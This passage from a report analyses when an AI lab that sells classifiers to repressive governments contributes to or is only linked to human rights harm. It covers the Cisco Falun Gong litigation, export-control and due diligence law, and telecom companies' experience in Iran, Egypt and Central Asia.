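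The OECD illustrates the threshold with Company X, a vendor of workplace surveillance. Its AI system analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages, and flags workers who show fatigue or often speak negatively about their employer. Company X sells the system to Company A, which has reportedly been in trouble for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A installs it in a warehouse and uses the results to dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD judges that Company X is contributing to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to harm people, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the buyer's record made the harm more likely.

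In the other version, a university obtains the same system for a study of worker productivity but also uses it to monitor its staff without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the university was not a foreseeably high-risk customer. Under the OECD's definitions, Company X is therefore only directly linked to the harm.

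The system has the same weak safeguards in both versions of the OECD's example, so its design alone did not make Company X a contributor. The intended use and the customer's record made the difference, because they determined what the vendor could foresee. The OECD changes both at once, so the example does not settle the case of a buyer with a bad record and a harmless stated purpose. For example, an interior ministry that has jailed bloggers might ask for a classifier "to study online debate". Given that record, the lab could not reasonably rely on the ministry's word, and would need either evidence of the purpose or limits on the use.

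Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, places contribution and linkage on a continuum. Where a case falls depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether the company knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020), from the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, confirms that a company can contribute to harm a third party does with its product. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) repeats some of that paper's examples. A company may contribute by customising a product in ways that make misuse more likely, by supplying a component that proves critical to the harm, or by failing to prohibit certain uses.

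### How a link becomes a contribution

A company that is directly linked to a harm can become a contributor if it does nothing to reduce the risk. In another of the OECD's examples, Company Y buys labelled images to train a system that detects skin cancer. The supplier's workers report that viewing graphic images has damaged their mental health, and the supplier offers them no support. Company Y is directly linked to that harm, and it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images without taking steps to reduce the risk.

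OHCHR explains the change as a form of facilitation. Once a bank knows about a client's abuse, its continued inaction can help the abuse persist. The bank could instead raise the problem with the client's board, persuade other lenders to do the same, or make further finance conditional on the client fixing it. A lab has similar options as long as the customer needs its service.

A company also cannot avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. Ruggie gives the example of a bank asked for a general loan by a private prison company accused of severe abuses. He says the bank ought to investigate very thoroughly and impose strict conditions, and that if it lends without doing either, it is "squarely in 'contribution' territory". OHCHR holds that a bank that knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent it is in principle only linked to the harm, even if the harm happens anyway.

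This gives a lab a good reason to investigate its customers, but an investigation doesn't excuse every sale. In BSR's flowchart, a company can contribute to a harm by facilitating or encouraging it, or through inadequate due diligence. So a lab that carefully researches a ministry and then builds the censorship tool it ordered has still contributed to the harm.

### Five cases

The following cases all involve speech that Article 19 of the Covenant protects. If a filter passes the Article 19(3) test, blocking the content does not violate anyone's right to expression, so there is no violation of that right for which the lab could share responsibility.

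**A newspaper misuses a standard moderation service.** A newspaper subscribes to a lab's service to remove abuse from its comment pages. Its owner later joins the government and has the staff change the settings so that the service also deletes criticism of ministers. The lab is only directly linked to this harm, because it sold the newspaper the same product as every other publisher, for a harmless purpose, and nothing in the newspaper's record suggested what would happen. *Addressing Adverse Human Rights Impacts Connected to Product Misuse* defines misuse as using a product for something other than its intended application, and treats it as one way a company can be directly linked to harm through a customer. The lab should press the newspaper to restore the old settings, but does not owe compensation to the readers whose comments were deleted. If readers complain and the lab renews the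 contract without raising the matter, the lab starts to contribute to the harm.

A lab that fine-tunes a classifier for a ministry on examples of dissent contributes substantially to the resulting harm. The lab learns from the examples that the harmful use is the intended one, and its fine-tuning makes the classifier much better at finding dissent. It does not cause the arrests, because the ministry still has to decide to make them. The lab should decline the order or stop work on it, and if people have already been harmed, it owes them remedy for its share of the harm.

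The lab would have a weak defence if it argued that its part was trivial because the ministry could have hired someone else. When the OECD found that Company X had contributed, it did not ask whether Company A could have bought a similar system elsewhere. If that were an excuse, every supplier in a competitive market could use it, and none would be responsible.

**A reseller hides the end user.** A reseller orders access to a safety classifier for "a public-sector client" in a country that jails critics, and refuses to name the client. The lab accepts the order, and the client turns out to be the secret police. The lab is contributing to the harm, because it should have known that the risk was serious and did nothing about it. Selling through a reseller does not protect the lab, since the United Nations counts indirect relationships in a company's value chain. BSR's *Best Practices for Human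 Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* acknowledges that vendors often lack full insight into who buys their products and how they use them, but concludes that vendors need their sales partners to address the risks too. The OECD suggests putting such requirements in the partners' contracts. If the lab had done so and had checked the order, but the reseller had deceived it with convincing papers from a hospital, the lab would be only directly linked to the harm.

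Suppose a security service downloads an open-weights classifier, trains it further on dissidents' posts and runs it on its own computers. The lab may have a business relationship with the service even though the service merely downloaded a file. Ruggie rejected a proposal to require "mutual commercial benefit" for such a relationship, partly because it would exclude many dealings between companies and state agencies. The OECD counts the distribution of open-source software as deployment, so the lab should have done due diligence before the release. If it did that properly, it is best described as directly linked to the harm, because the security service adapted the model and the lab neither knew about it nor encouraged it.

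This is the least certain of the five verdicts. BSR regards a developer as linked to the harm when its chatbot has robust protections but bad actors break them to create disinformation. A classifier that applies any policy its operator writes has no such protections, so more depends on what the lab did before release. A lab that never considered censorship, or that advertised the model to security agencies, would be contributing to the harm. A lab that is only linked would have hardly any leverage over a service that already has the weights.

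**A lab itself operates a filter that a government ordered.** Suppose the government orders the lab to block all of its chatbot's answers about a recent protest. The lab is causing the harm to its users' right to information, rather than only contributing to it, because its filter is enough to withhold the answers. This is true even though the lab would not have blocked anything without the order, since the order alone blocks nothing. The United Nations' diagram of a company causing harm includes possible pressure from a third party, so acting under pressure does not by itself reduce the company's involvement.

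If the lab also reports the users who asked and the police arrest them, it is contributing to the arrests, as in the United Nations' example of user data. The lab should stop both practices. Where local law makes that impossible, it should limit the damage as far as it can and consider leaving the country. The United Nations also tells companies to treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross abuses, which generally include torture and prolonged arbitrary detention, as a legal compliance issue. The lab should treat the risk of helping to identify critics who face such abuses the same way.

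### Objections

A supplier has to consider what it could foresee about this product and this customer, but the standard does not require it to foresee everything. OHCHR says that it would be unreasonable to treat a bank as contributing to every harm associated with its products regardless of its efforts, and the OECD's university example applies the same principle to AI. Suppliers of general-purpose models object that they cannot foresee every use. BSR partly supports them, because it considers the companies closest to a particular use better placed to spot its risks, although those companies may lack the staff or skills to act. OHCHR B-Tech's companion paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), makes the related point that the UN Guiding Principles are a way for technology companies to focus their attention and resources.

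What a supplier can foresee also changes as evidence accumulates. The OECD's examples of what makes a harm foreseeable include numerous reports that similar AI systems have been misused. After the leaked Chinese dataset and OpenAI's reports on monitoring tools, a lab that sells text classifiers can hardly claim that political censorship was unforeseeable.

A more practical objection is that the line between contribution and linkage is too vague for a sales team to apply. OHCHR admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, and BSR says the distinction can be blurred and shift over time. Companies can exploit this vagueness. The Thun Group of large banks argued in a 2017 paper that banks would generally contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat their employees. Ruggie called this arbitrary, and noted that the banks had classified several hypothetical cases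 as mere linkage when they could be contribution. Even after OHCHR's advice, the banks maintained that contribution was "rare" when they provided financial services, according to *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*.

Still, a sales team rarely needs to settle the exact category, because both require the lab to identify the risk and try to prevent it before a sale. Ruggie observed that, whatever label the Thun paper gave its hypothetical banks, they sensibly gathered information, used their influence or declined the deal. The OECD suggests criteria to flag high-risk sales for further checks before approval. A salesperson can notice that the buyer is a police force or that the training examples mention the president, and pass the order to someone with more expertise.

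The category matters most after a harm, when it determines who owes remedy. The objection still largely holds here, because a lab that classifies its own conduct saves money by calling it linkage. OHCHR recommends settling disputes over the category through dialogue with the people affected or a legitimate grievance process. But if a lab denies contributing to the harm, OHCHR does not expect it to provide remedy until a court or other binding process requires it to. Lawmakers could make the distinction matter more by reflecting it in technology regulation, as OHCHR B-Tech's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* advises.

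The state bears the primary responsibility for repressing its people. The ministry chose to jail the blogger, and a foreign company can't make it respect the law. But responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. The lab is still involved even if it lacks influence over the ministry, as OHCHR makes clear in the case of banks. A lack of influence only limits what the lab can achieve after delivery.

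## What does the law require of a supplier?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a lab that contributes to repression owes the victims remedy, but a court can order that remedy only if a law applies to the lab. The nearest precedent is a case involving Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of network equipment, in which the US Supreme Court closed the main federal route for victims to bring such claims in June 2026. Export controls and European due diligence laws remain, but they do not affect most sales of safety tools.

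### The case against Cisco

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They accused the company of helping to design the Golden Shield, a national system for monitoring the internet. No court has tried the facts. Cisco asked for the suit to be dismissed at the outset, when judges must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

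The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023) sets out those allegations at length. Chinese officials wanted to identify Falun Gong believers from their online activity but lacked the technology. Cisco's chief executive met China's president repeatedly from 1998, and in 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design. Cisco's engineers allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet use typical of believers, so the system could pick out individuals, and added new signatures in regular software upgrades. The company also trained officers of Office 610, the Communist Party body in charge of suppressing the movement.

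The plaintiffs were thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen, two of them acting for relatives who had died or disappeared. They alleged that the Golden Shield had identified them all before their arrest, and that interrogators then used its records. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes their brief's account of officers drenching one man in ice water while bringing up his emails and a website he had created anonymously.

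The signature library is the most instructive part of the case for an AI lab. It did the same job as a classifier fine-tuned on examples of dissent, and the upgrades resemble the retraining a ministry would need as critics changed their vocabulary.

Cisco denies the allegations. It says it does not customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026), and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)* reports its claim that it sells the same equipment in China as elsewhere. "We don't sell instruments of torture," its lawyer told the appeal court, according to the Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case saying Cisco helped Chinese harm*. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026)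 describes a document that seems inconsistent with the first claim, a 2008 company presentation that said Cisco products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. The presentation is evidence of what Cisco was offering to do, but it does not prove that the equipment led the police to any particular plaintiff.

### How the case reached the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs relied mainly on two federal statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over a tort, or civil wrong, that violates international law, but it does not list those torts. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges could cautiously recognise new claims under the statute. A plaintiff had to show that the rule of international law was definite and widely accepted, and that a court could prudently allow the claim without action by Congress. The Torture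 Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows damages against an individual who, with a foreign state's authority, "subjects" someone to torture or extrajudicial killing.

A district court dismissed the suit in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in July 2023. It held that a company aids and abets a violation of international law if it knowingly gives assistance that has a substantial effect on the violation. The company need not want the victims to suffer. This standard is close to the OECD's idea of a substantial contribution to a foreseeable harm, although knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability. The judges allowed the claim against Cisco under the 1789 statute because much of the alleged conduct took place in California. They upheld the dismissal of the same claims against the executives but let the US citizen sue them under the torture act.

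Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part. A verdict against Cisco would require a finding that China's Communist Party and security ministry had violated international law, and Christen thought such a finding could seriously damage relations between the United States and China.

### The decision of 23 June 2026

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. It also held, by eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not make people liable for aiding and abetting.

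Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the 1789 statute gives courts jurisdiction but creates no right to sue, and that creating such rights is a job for Congress. In other areas of law, the Court had already held that judges must not create a new remedy if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett found two such reasons that apply to every case under the statute. The suits affect foreign policy, because even a claim against an American company makes a court examine what a foreign government did, and Congress had supplied its own remedy in the torture act. *Sosa* had left room for a narrow class of new claims, but Barrett concluded that this class is "a null set". Because courts cannot create a claim for the abuse itself, they also cannot create one for helping with it. The opinion does not affect claims for three offences familiar in the eighteenth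 century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

Barrett reasoned that the torture act's text does not mention aiding and abetting, and that to "subject" a person to torture means to cause them to undergo it. She accepted that someone who orders torture can be liable, but a supplier is usually one or more steps removed from the torturer. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed that the act does not cover aiding and abetting, but rejected any suggestion that Congress must use particular words to make helpers liable.

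Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from both holdings, and Kagan and Jackson joined her on the 1789 statute. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids both the alleged abuses and aiding them. On foreign policy, Sotomayor pointed out that Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China was not a party and had filed no objection. *Sosa* already allowed judges to reject a particular suit that would cause diplomatic trouble. The statute had not flooded the courts either, since plaintiffs had brought only 300 cases under it by 2022, and 52 had succeeded. Barrett replied that many more cases had ended in large settlements and that the new rule gave defendants clarity.

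Sotomayor argued that a company that set up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools would, in ordinary English, have subjected the victims to torture. Under the majority's reading of the torture act, the company would not be liable unless it did something closer to ordering the abuse.

Supporters and critics of the decision largely agree on how much it changes. Davis Polk's *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026), written by Cisco's own lawyers, calls it a significant win for corporate defendants. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks it may be the final chapter in the statute's modern history. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* calls it a travesty for survivors. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that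 the decision clears the way for American companies to help repressive governments watch their people.

That last conclusion is right about federal damages claims but too broad as a description of the law. The justices decided who may create a right to sue. They did not find that Cisco had behaved properly or make it lawful to assist torture.

### Which claims remain?

The case continues. The plaintiffs had also sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law, and they now argue that the Alien Tort Statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over those claims. The parties filed briefs on this question on 2 September 2026, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026). Cisco replies that the plaintiffs raised the argument too late, and that hearing the claims would exceed the power the Constitution gives federal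 courts. The post, whose writer joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that they should win and notes that the claims would otherwise have to go to a state court. The same blog reports that the decision has begun to affect other cases, with a federal appeals court overturning a $42 million verdict against CACI, a military contractor, for detainees tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists other possible routes: foreign law, the torture act, the Anti-Terrorism Act and a federal law on human trafficking. The three statutes would help few of the people a safety classifier might expose, and would not help a blogger jailed for a joke about the president. The torture act now applies only to those who subject the victim to torture or killing, the Anti-Terrorism Act compensates Americans injured by international terrorism, and the trafficking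 law deals mainly with forced labour and sexual exploitation.

State tort law is more promising for someone suing a Californian lab, but the blogger would have to persuade a judge that California law applies to an arrest abroad and that the lab shares liability for what the police did. The blogger's federal claim was already weak before *Cisco*, because *Sosa* had rejected a claim for arbitrary detention. Torture victims therefore lost more from the 2026 decision than people whom a court had imprisoned for their opinions.

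### European export control

Unlike a lawsuit, export licensing can stop a sale before anyone is hurt, but only if the rules cover the product. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco in court, stresses that US Commerce Department regulations permitted the company's sales to Chinese law enforcement.

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its annex lists items that always need a licence, including equipment that intercepts mobile calls and systems that search a national network's traffic for named people. Article 5 extends the controls to unlisted cyber-surveillance items. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing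 data from information and telecommunication systems.

An exporter needs a licence if a national authority informs it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intended use through its own due diligence, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

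The weakness of the second duty is that it depends on what the exporter's due diligence has found, and Article 5 does not separately require any particular investigation. European Commission guidelines from 2024 recommend checking the product, the customer and the risk of diversion, but they do not bind exporters. A lab that asks a ministry no questions may therefore have nothing to report, though the UN Guiding Principles do not accept this as an excuse.

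The purpose of a **text classifier** mostly determines whether it falls within the definition. The Commission's guidelines treat an item as specially designed if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. They treat surveillance as covert when the people concerned cannot readily notice it. A standard classifier for removing abuse from comment pages does not meet the first condition. A classifier that a lab fine-tunes to find government critics and connects to account records probably meets both, since people who post publicly still do not know that the police are sorting their posts. If the same classifier deletes posts and keeps no record of who wrote them, it probably falls outside the definition, because it censors posts without monitoring particular people. Article 5 therefore gives critics much less protection against censorship than against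 identification.

The regulation controls exports, so it is also hard to apply to a **hosted moderation service**. An export includes sending software abroad electronically or making it available there in electronic form. A lab that sends model weights to a ministry's servers abroad is plainly exporting software. If the ministry uploads posts and receives only labels, the software stays where it was, and it is unclear whether the regulation treats this remote use as an export. A lab in this position should ask its national authority before it signs a contract.

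**Activation steering** almost certainly falls outside, as do refusal training and most system prompts, because none of them collects or analyses data about people.

The regulation applies to exports from the EU, so an American lab that supplies a classifier directly from California needs to check American rules.

### The US Entity List

The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, public bodies and individuals that the US Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee of several departments decides who goes on it. Anyone sending a listed party goods, software or technology covered by US export rules must get a licence, often even for products that other customers can buy without one. Commerce may apply a presumption of denial to licence applications.

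The US Commerce Department can use its Entity List in human rights cases. In October 2019, it added surveillance and AI companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime, along with police bodies in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs on a large scale. In 2023, it amended its rules to confirm that protecting human rights is a foreign policy interest that can justify a listing. It has also listed suppliers, including the filtering company Sandvine and the spyware company NSO.

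The controls that come with a listing still apply to American-made items when someone resells them abroad. They also apply to some foreign products that contain enough American content or derive from certain American technology. A lab could therefore break the rules by sending a fine-tuned classifier to a reseller if the lab knows that a listed police force will receive it.

But the list has three gaps that matter for safety tools. Most ministries that jail critics are not on it, and the list itself does not require a lab to assess an unlisted customer's human rights record. The export rules generally do not apply to software that a developer has published for anyone to download, including most open-weight models. Commerce has also generally treated online access to software that stays on the provider's servers as a service, not an export. A lab might therefore need a licence to send a listed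 police bureau a classifier file, but not to classify posts for the bureau through a hosted service.

Treasury Department sanctions can close the last gap, because they usually prohibit services as well as goods. They apply only if the Treasury has sanctioned the customer, so a lab has to check both lists.

### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns part of the voluntary standard into law for large companies and also covers environmental harm. The EU adopted it in 2024 and cut it back through a package of amendments called Omnibus I, which received final approval in February 2026.

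The original directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. The final thresholds are more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many employees it has. Member states must write the rules into national law by July 2028, and companies must comply from July 2029.

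Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are well above the threshold for non-EU companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered if their European sales exceed it for long enough, which is likely given their growth. Mistral, a French lab, would be covered only if it met both tests for EU companies, and it employs far fewer than 5,000 people. A start-up that builds a censorship classifier for a whole country could be too small for the directive to cover.

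Even if the directive covered a lab, it would not apply to what a ministry does with a classifier after buying it. The directive applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes suppliers, but on the customer's side it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A claimant could argue that fine-tuning a model to find dissidents is part of the lab's own operations, and that the directive therefore applies, but no court has tested this argument.

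National supervisors will be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus changes removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so victims will have to rely on each country's law.

### French law

France passed a similar law, the duty of vigilance law, in 2017, before the EU did. It covers companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities, the companies they control, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which they have an established relationship. The plan must include a map of risks, regular assessments and a way for people to report risks.

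France's duty of vigilance law does not mention customers. Its reference to a company's "own activities" leaves more room than the EU directive does for a claim about a harmful sale, but the law does not cover Mistral, which is too small, or the American labs, which are not based in France. A court can order a company to comply, with a penalty for each day of delay, and can award damages to people whom a proper plan would have protected. France's Constitutional Council struck out the law's fines in 2017.

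French criminal law applies to companies of any size. In 2011, human rights groups filed a complaint against Amesys, a French company that had sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. A second complaint, in 2017, concerned a system that a successor firm, Nexa Technologies, had sold to Egypt. In 2021, investigating judges charged both companies and several executives with complicity in torture, and in the Egyptian case also with complicity in enforced disappearance. The charges against Amesys stood, but in 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal cancelled those against Nexa and its executives, who became "assisted witnesses" and can still be investigated.

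Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly helped with the crime. France's highest court ruled in 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' aims, because knowledge is enough. The Ninth Circuit later held the same for civil claims. A lab that receives a ministry's examples of dissent, and knows that the police torture the people who wrote them, could face a serious criminal risk in France. But that risk can be slow to materialise. After the Amesys complaint, ten years passed before judges brought charges.

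### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including some that police use to profile people. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks to fundamental rights from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Public bodies that deploy such systems must usually assess their effect on the people concerned.

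None of these provisions requires a lab to investigate a customer's human rights record. A general text moderation tool is not on the high-risk list, although a version that police use to profile suspects might be. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights, but the assessment covers the model and its effects in the EU market. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Its most important limit is that it covers only systems that companies supply or use in the EU, or whose output is used there. If a European lab builds a classifier solely for a ministry on another continent, and the ministry uses the results at home, the act gives the ministry's critics little or no protection.

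| Law | Who is bound | Must the supplier assess its customers? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute, after *Cisco* | Defendants in three historical kinds of case | No | Damages |
| US torture act | Individuals who subject someone to torture or killing, but not those who only aid it | No | Damages |
| US state tort law | Companies and individuals within a state court's reach | No express duty; knowledge of the risk may matter | Damages |
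| EU dual-use regulation, Article 5 | Exporters of cyber-surveillance items from the EU | Expected in guidelines; the exporter must report repressive uses it knows of | Penalties set by each member state |
| US Entity List | Anyone dealing in items covered by US export rules | Must avoid unlicensed supply to listed parties; no general human rights review | Civil fines, loss of export privileges, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
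| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | Companies above the size thresholds | Not for customers' use of a product | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| French duty of vigilance law | Large companies based in France | Not expressly | Court orders with daily penalties, and damages |
| French criminal law | Companies and individuals within French jurisdiction | No, but knowingly helping with a crime is an offence | Prison for individuals, fines for companies |
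| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of AI in the EU | No | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, less for other breaches |

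## What happened when telecom companies faced repressive governments?

The laws on export, liability and due diligence mostly leave a supplier to decide whether to serve a repressive government. Phone companies faced that decision long before AI labs did, and local law often allowed the government's demand. Their experience is the best available evidence of whether a company can foresee such demands, resist them or leave safely.

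### How governments get into a phone network

Lawful interception is a standard network function that copies a chosen customer's calls and messages to the police. "Lawful" means only that the interception complies with local law. The operator normally activates the function for a named target, usually after seeing a warrant. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, links the function's spread to a US wiretapping law, because manufacturers such as Nokia and Cisco complied by building it into their equipment as standard. Police in Sweden and Iran can therefore use much the same technology under very different courts.

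The police may also ask for historical data, such as whom a customer called and from where. An employee has to look up the records, so the company sees each request and has a chance to refuse it.

Direct access removes that chance, because the security service connects its own equipment to the network and takes the data it wants without asking the operator. The operator may not know whom the service is watching, how many people it is watching or whether a judge has approved the surveillance. It receives no individual requests that it could refuse or count in a public report.

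Mobile operators need a licence, so governments can make interception or direct access a condition of granting one and later threaten to withdraw it. A Nokia Siemens spokesperson told BBC News (2010) that an operator that wants a licence must have a standard surveillance capability. An operator therefore has the most freedom to object before it accepts the licence and spends money on a network.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

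Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture that sold equipment to telecom operators, sold Iran Telecom a product called the Monitoring Centre in the second half of 2008, according to Index on Censorship's *Nokia Siemens aiding Iran phone monitoring* (2009). In a monitoring centre, officers listen to and record calls copied through lawful interception.

In June 2009, the Iranian government violently suppressed mass protests over a disputed presidential election, and journalists began asking about the sale. The company replied in *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* (2009) that the equipment monitored only local voice calls, that it had supplied nothing to filter the internet, and that EU and US law required networks to have the same capability. As far as anyone has shown, this described the product accurately enough, but it did not address Iran's record as a customer.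 Iran had been jailing dissidents for decades, so the company could have foreseen the misuse without special knowledge of the technology.

In February 2010, the European Parliament passed a resolution criticising Nokia Siemens Networks for supplying censorship and surveillance technology. The company told BBC News that the censorship claim was wrong. That objection is fair, because a monitoring centre records calls but doesn't block anything. At a parliamentary hearing that June, Barry French, the company's head of corporate affairs, accepted part of the blame. Nokia Siemens Networks' *Statement to the [European Parliament] Public Hearing on New Information Technologies* concedes that the company "should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance". A European Commission official at the hearing rejected legal restrictions on such sales but welcomed voluntary agreements, according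 to *Nokia Siemens rues Iran crackdown role* (2010).

Nokia Siemens Networks also announced that it had stopped all its monitoring-centre work in Iran in 2009, had sold that business the same year and would no longer supply the product to any country. But it sold the business in March 2009, before the protests, so the sale cannot have been a response to them. The buyer was an investment fund, and the business continued under the name Trovicor. Iran kept its equipment, and other governments could buy from the new owner. EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* reported that Nokia Siemens Networks went on selling the interception function inside networks. French defended this "passive" technology because it needs instructions, usually accompanied by a warrant, but that requirement is a safeguard only where the courts are independent or the operator can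 refuse.

The equipment's effect on particular people is less clear. Isa Saharkhiz, a journalist jailed after the election, sued the company in the United States in 2010, alleging that its technology had helped the authorities trace him. He withdrew the suit later that year, so no court ruled on the claim.

### Vodafone in Egypt

The British operator Vodafone already had a network, staff and millions of customers in Egypt when protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in January 2011. The government ordered operators to suspend service in selected areas, and Vodafone shut down its whole network on 28 January. It said Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and that it was "obliged to comply", according to RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*. The penalties for refusing included prison for managers and suspension of the licence, according to *Vodafone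 in Egypt*, a business-school teaching case from ESMT Berlin.

Vodafone restored service over the weekend, and the authorities then used its network to send their own text messages. Satter (2011), in *Vodafone*, quotes one that a reporter received that Sunday. It called on "honest and loyal men to confront the traitors and criminals" and listed the sender only as "Vodafone".

On 3 February, Vodafone publicly objected, saying that it had not written the messages, could not negotiate their content and had told the authorities that they should be clearly attributable, according to NDN's *Vodafone "Forced" to Send Pro-Government Messages in Egypt* (2011). Vodafone's competitor Mobinil received the same orders but made it clear that the messages came from the Interior Ministry, as ESMT Berlin recounts. This did not stop the propaganda, but it told customers who was behind it. TheFonecast's *Vodafone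 Egypt responds to the Egyptian crisis* (2011) quotes an earlier statement in which Vodafone said it had "no legal or practical options" except to comply with the shutdown. That may well be true of the shutdown, but Mobinil's conduct suggests that operators had some choice about the messages.

*How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, argues that it is no longer enough for companies to say they had no choice. When a government applies its law in ways that undermine human rights, IHRB wants companies to ask probing questions and push for answers before they comply. A manager facing prison may have only minutes to ask them, which makes preparation more important. The emergency powers were in a 2003 telecommunications act, so Vodafone had eight years to consider how the government might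 use them. It could have decided in advance who would receive an order, what it would demand in writing and how it would label a government message.

The shutdown left people unable to use their mobile phones to reach relatives or call an ambulance on one of the deadliest days of the uprising. The text messages are much harder to link to any particular attack. Vodafone, Nokia, TeliaSonera and Telenor later joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members make commitments on expression and privacy.

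### TeliaSonera in Central Asia

In April 2012, the Swedish public broadcaster SVT revealed that TeliaSonera, a Swedish-Finnish operator, had agreed to give security services direct access to its networks in several former Soviet countries, which went far beyond complying with an emergency order. SVT's *Teliasonera negotiated directly with the Karimov regime* describes documents showing that the services could control the networks remotely and obtain calls, text messages and customers' locations. In Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, the services used a system called SORM, and governments often made access a condition of the company's contracts, according to The Local's *TeliaSonera 'profits by helping dictators spy'* (2012).

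TeliaSonera knew about the arrangement, though it could not see each use of it. Access Now, a digital rights group, collected reports that security officers worked inside the operator's offices. EFF, another digital rights group, quotes a whistle-blower who told SVT that there was "no limit to how much wiretapping is done". The company's chief executive defended its presence by arguing that phone and internet access contributes to economic growth and an open society.

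The Local reported that the wiretaps had led to arrests of opposition members. In Azerbaijan, the security service questioned a man because he had voted for Armenia in the 2009 Eurovision Song Contest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeliaSonera sells black boxes to dictators*. The two countries were in conflict, and anyone with the network's records could identify people who had voted for Armenia. ICIJ (2012), a network of investigative journalists, relayed accounts of arbitrary imprisonment, attempted murder and forced confinement in mental institutions. These accounts come from the people affected and the reporters who interviewed them, and they do not establish what part the phone data played in each case.

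Access Now compared this record with the company's policy of preferring written demands from the authorities. Such a policy can work for historical data requests, but when the authorities have direct access, the company receives no demands to review.

In a separate scandal, SVT reported in September 2012 that TeliaSonera had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for licences in Uzbekistan to a woman close to the president's daughter. TRACE International, an anti-bribery organisation, puts the alleged payments at about $331 million and says the case was settled in 2017. The penalties were for corruption, and the people whom the security services had watched received nothing from the case.

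In 2015, while the bribery investigations were under way, TeliaSonera announced that it would leave the region. In 2018 it sold its Azerbaijani and Uzbek operators to state bodies and its Kazakh operator to a state-controlled telecom company. Leaving ended its own involvement but gave customers no protection, and governments that already had access to the networks now owned them too.

### Telenor in Myanmar before the coup

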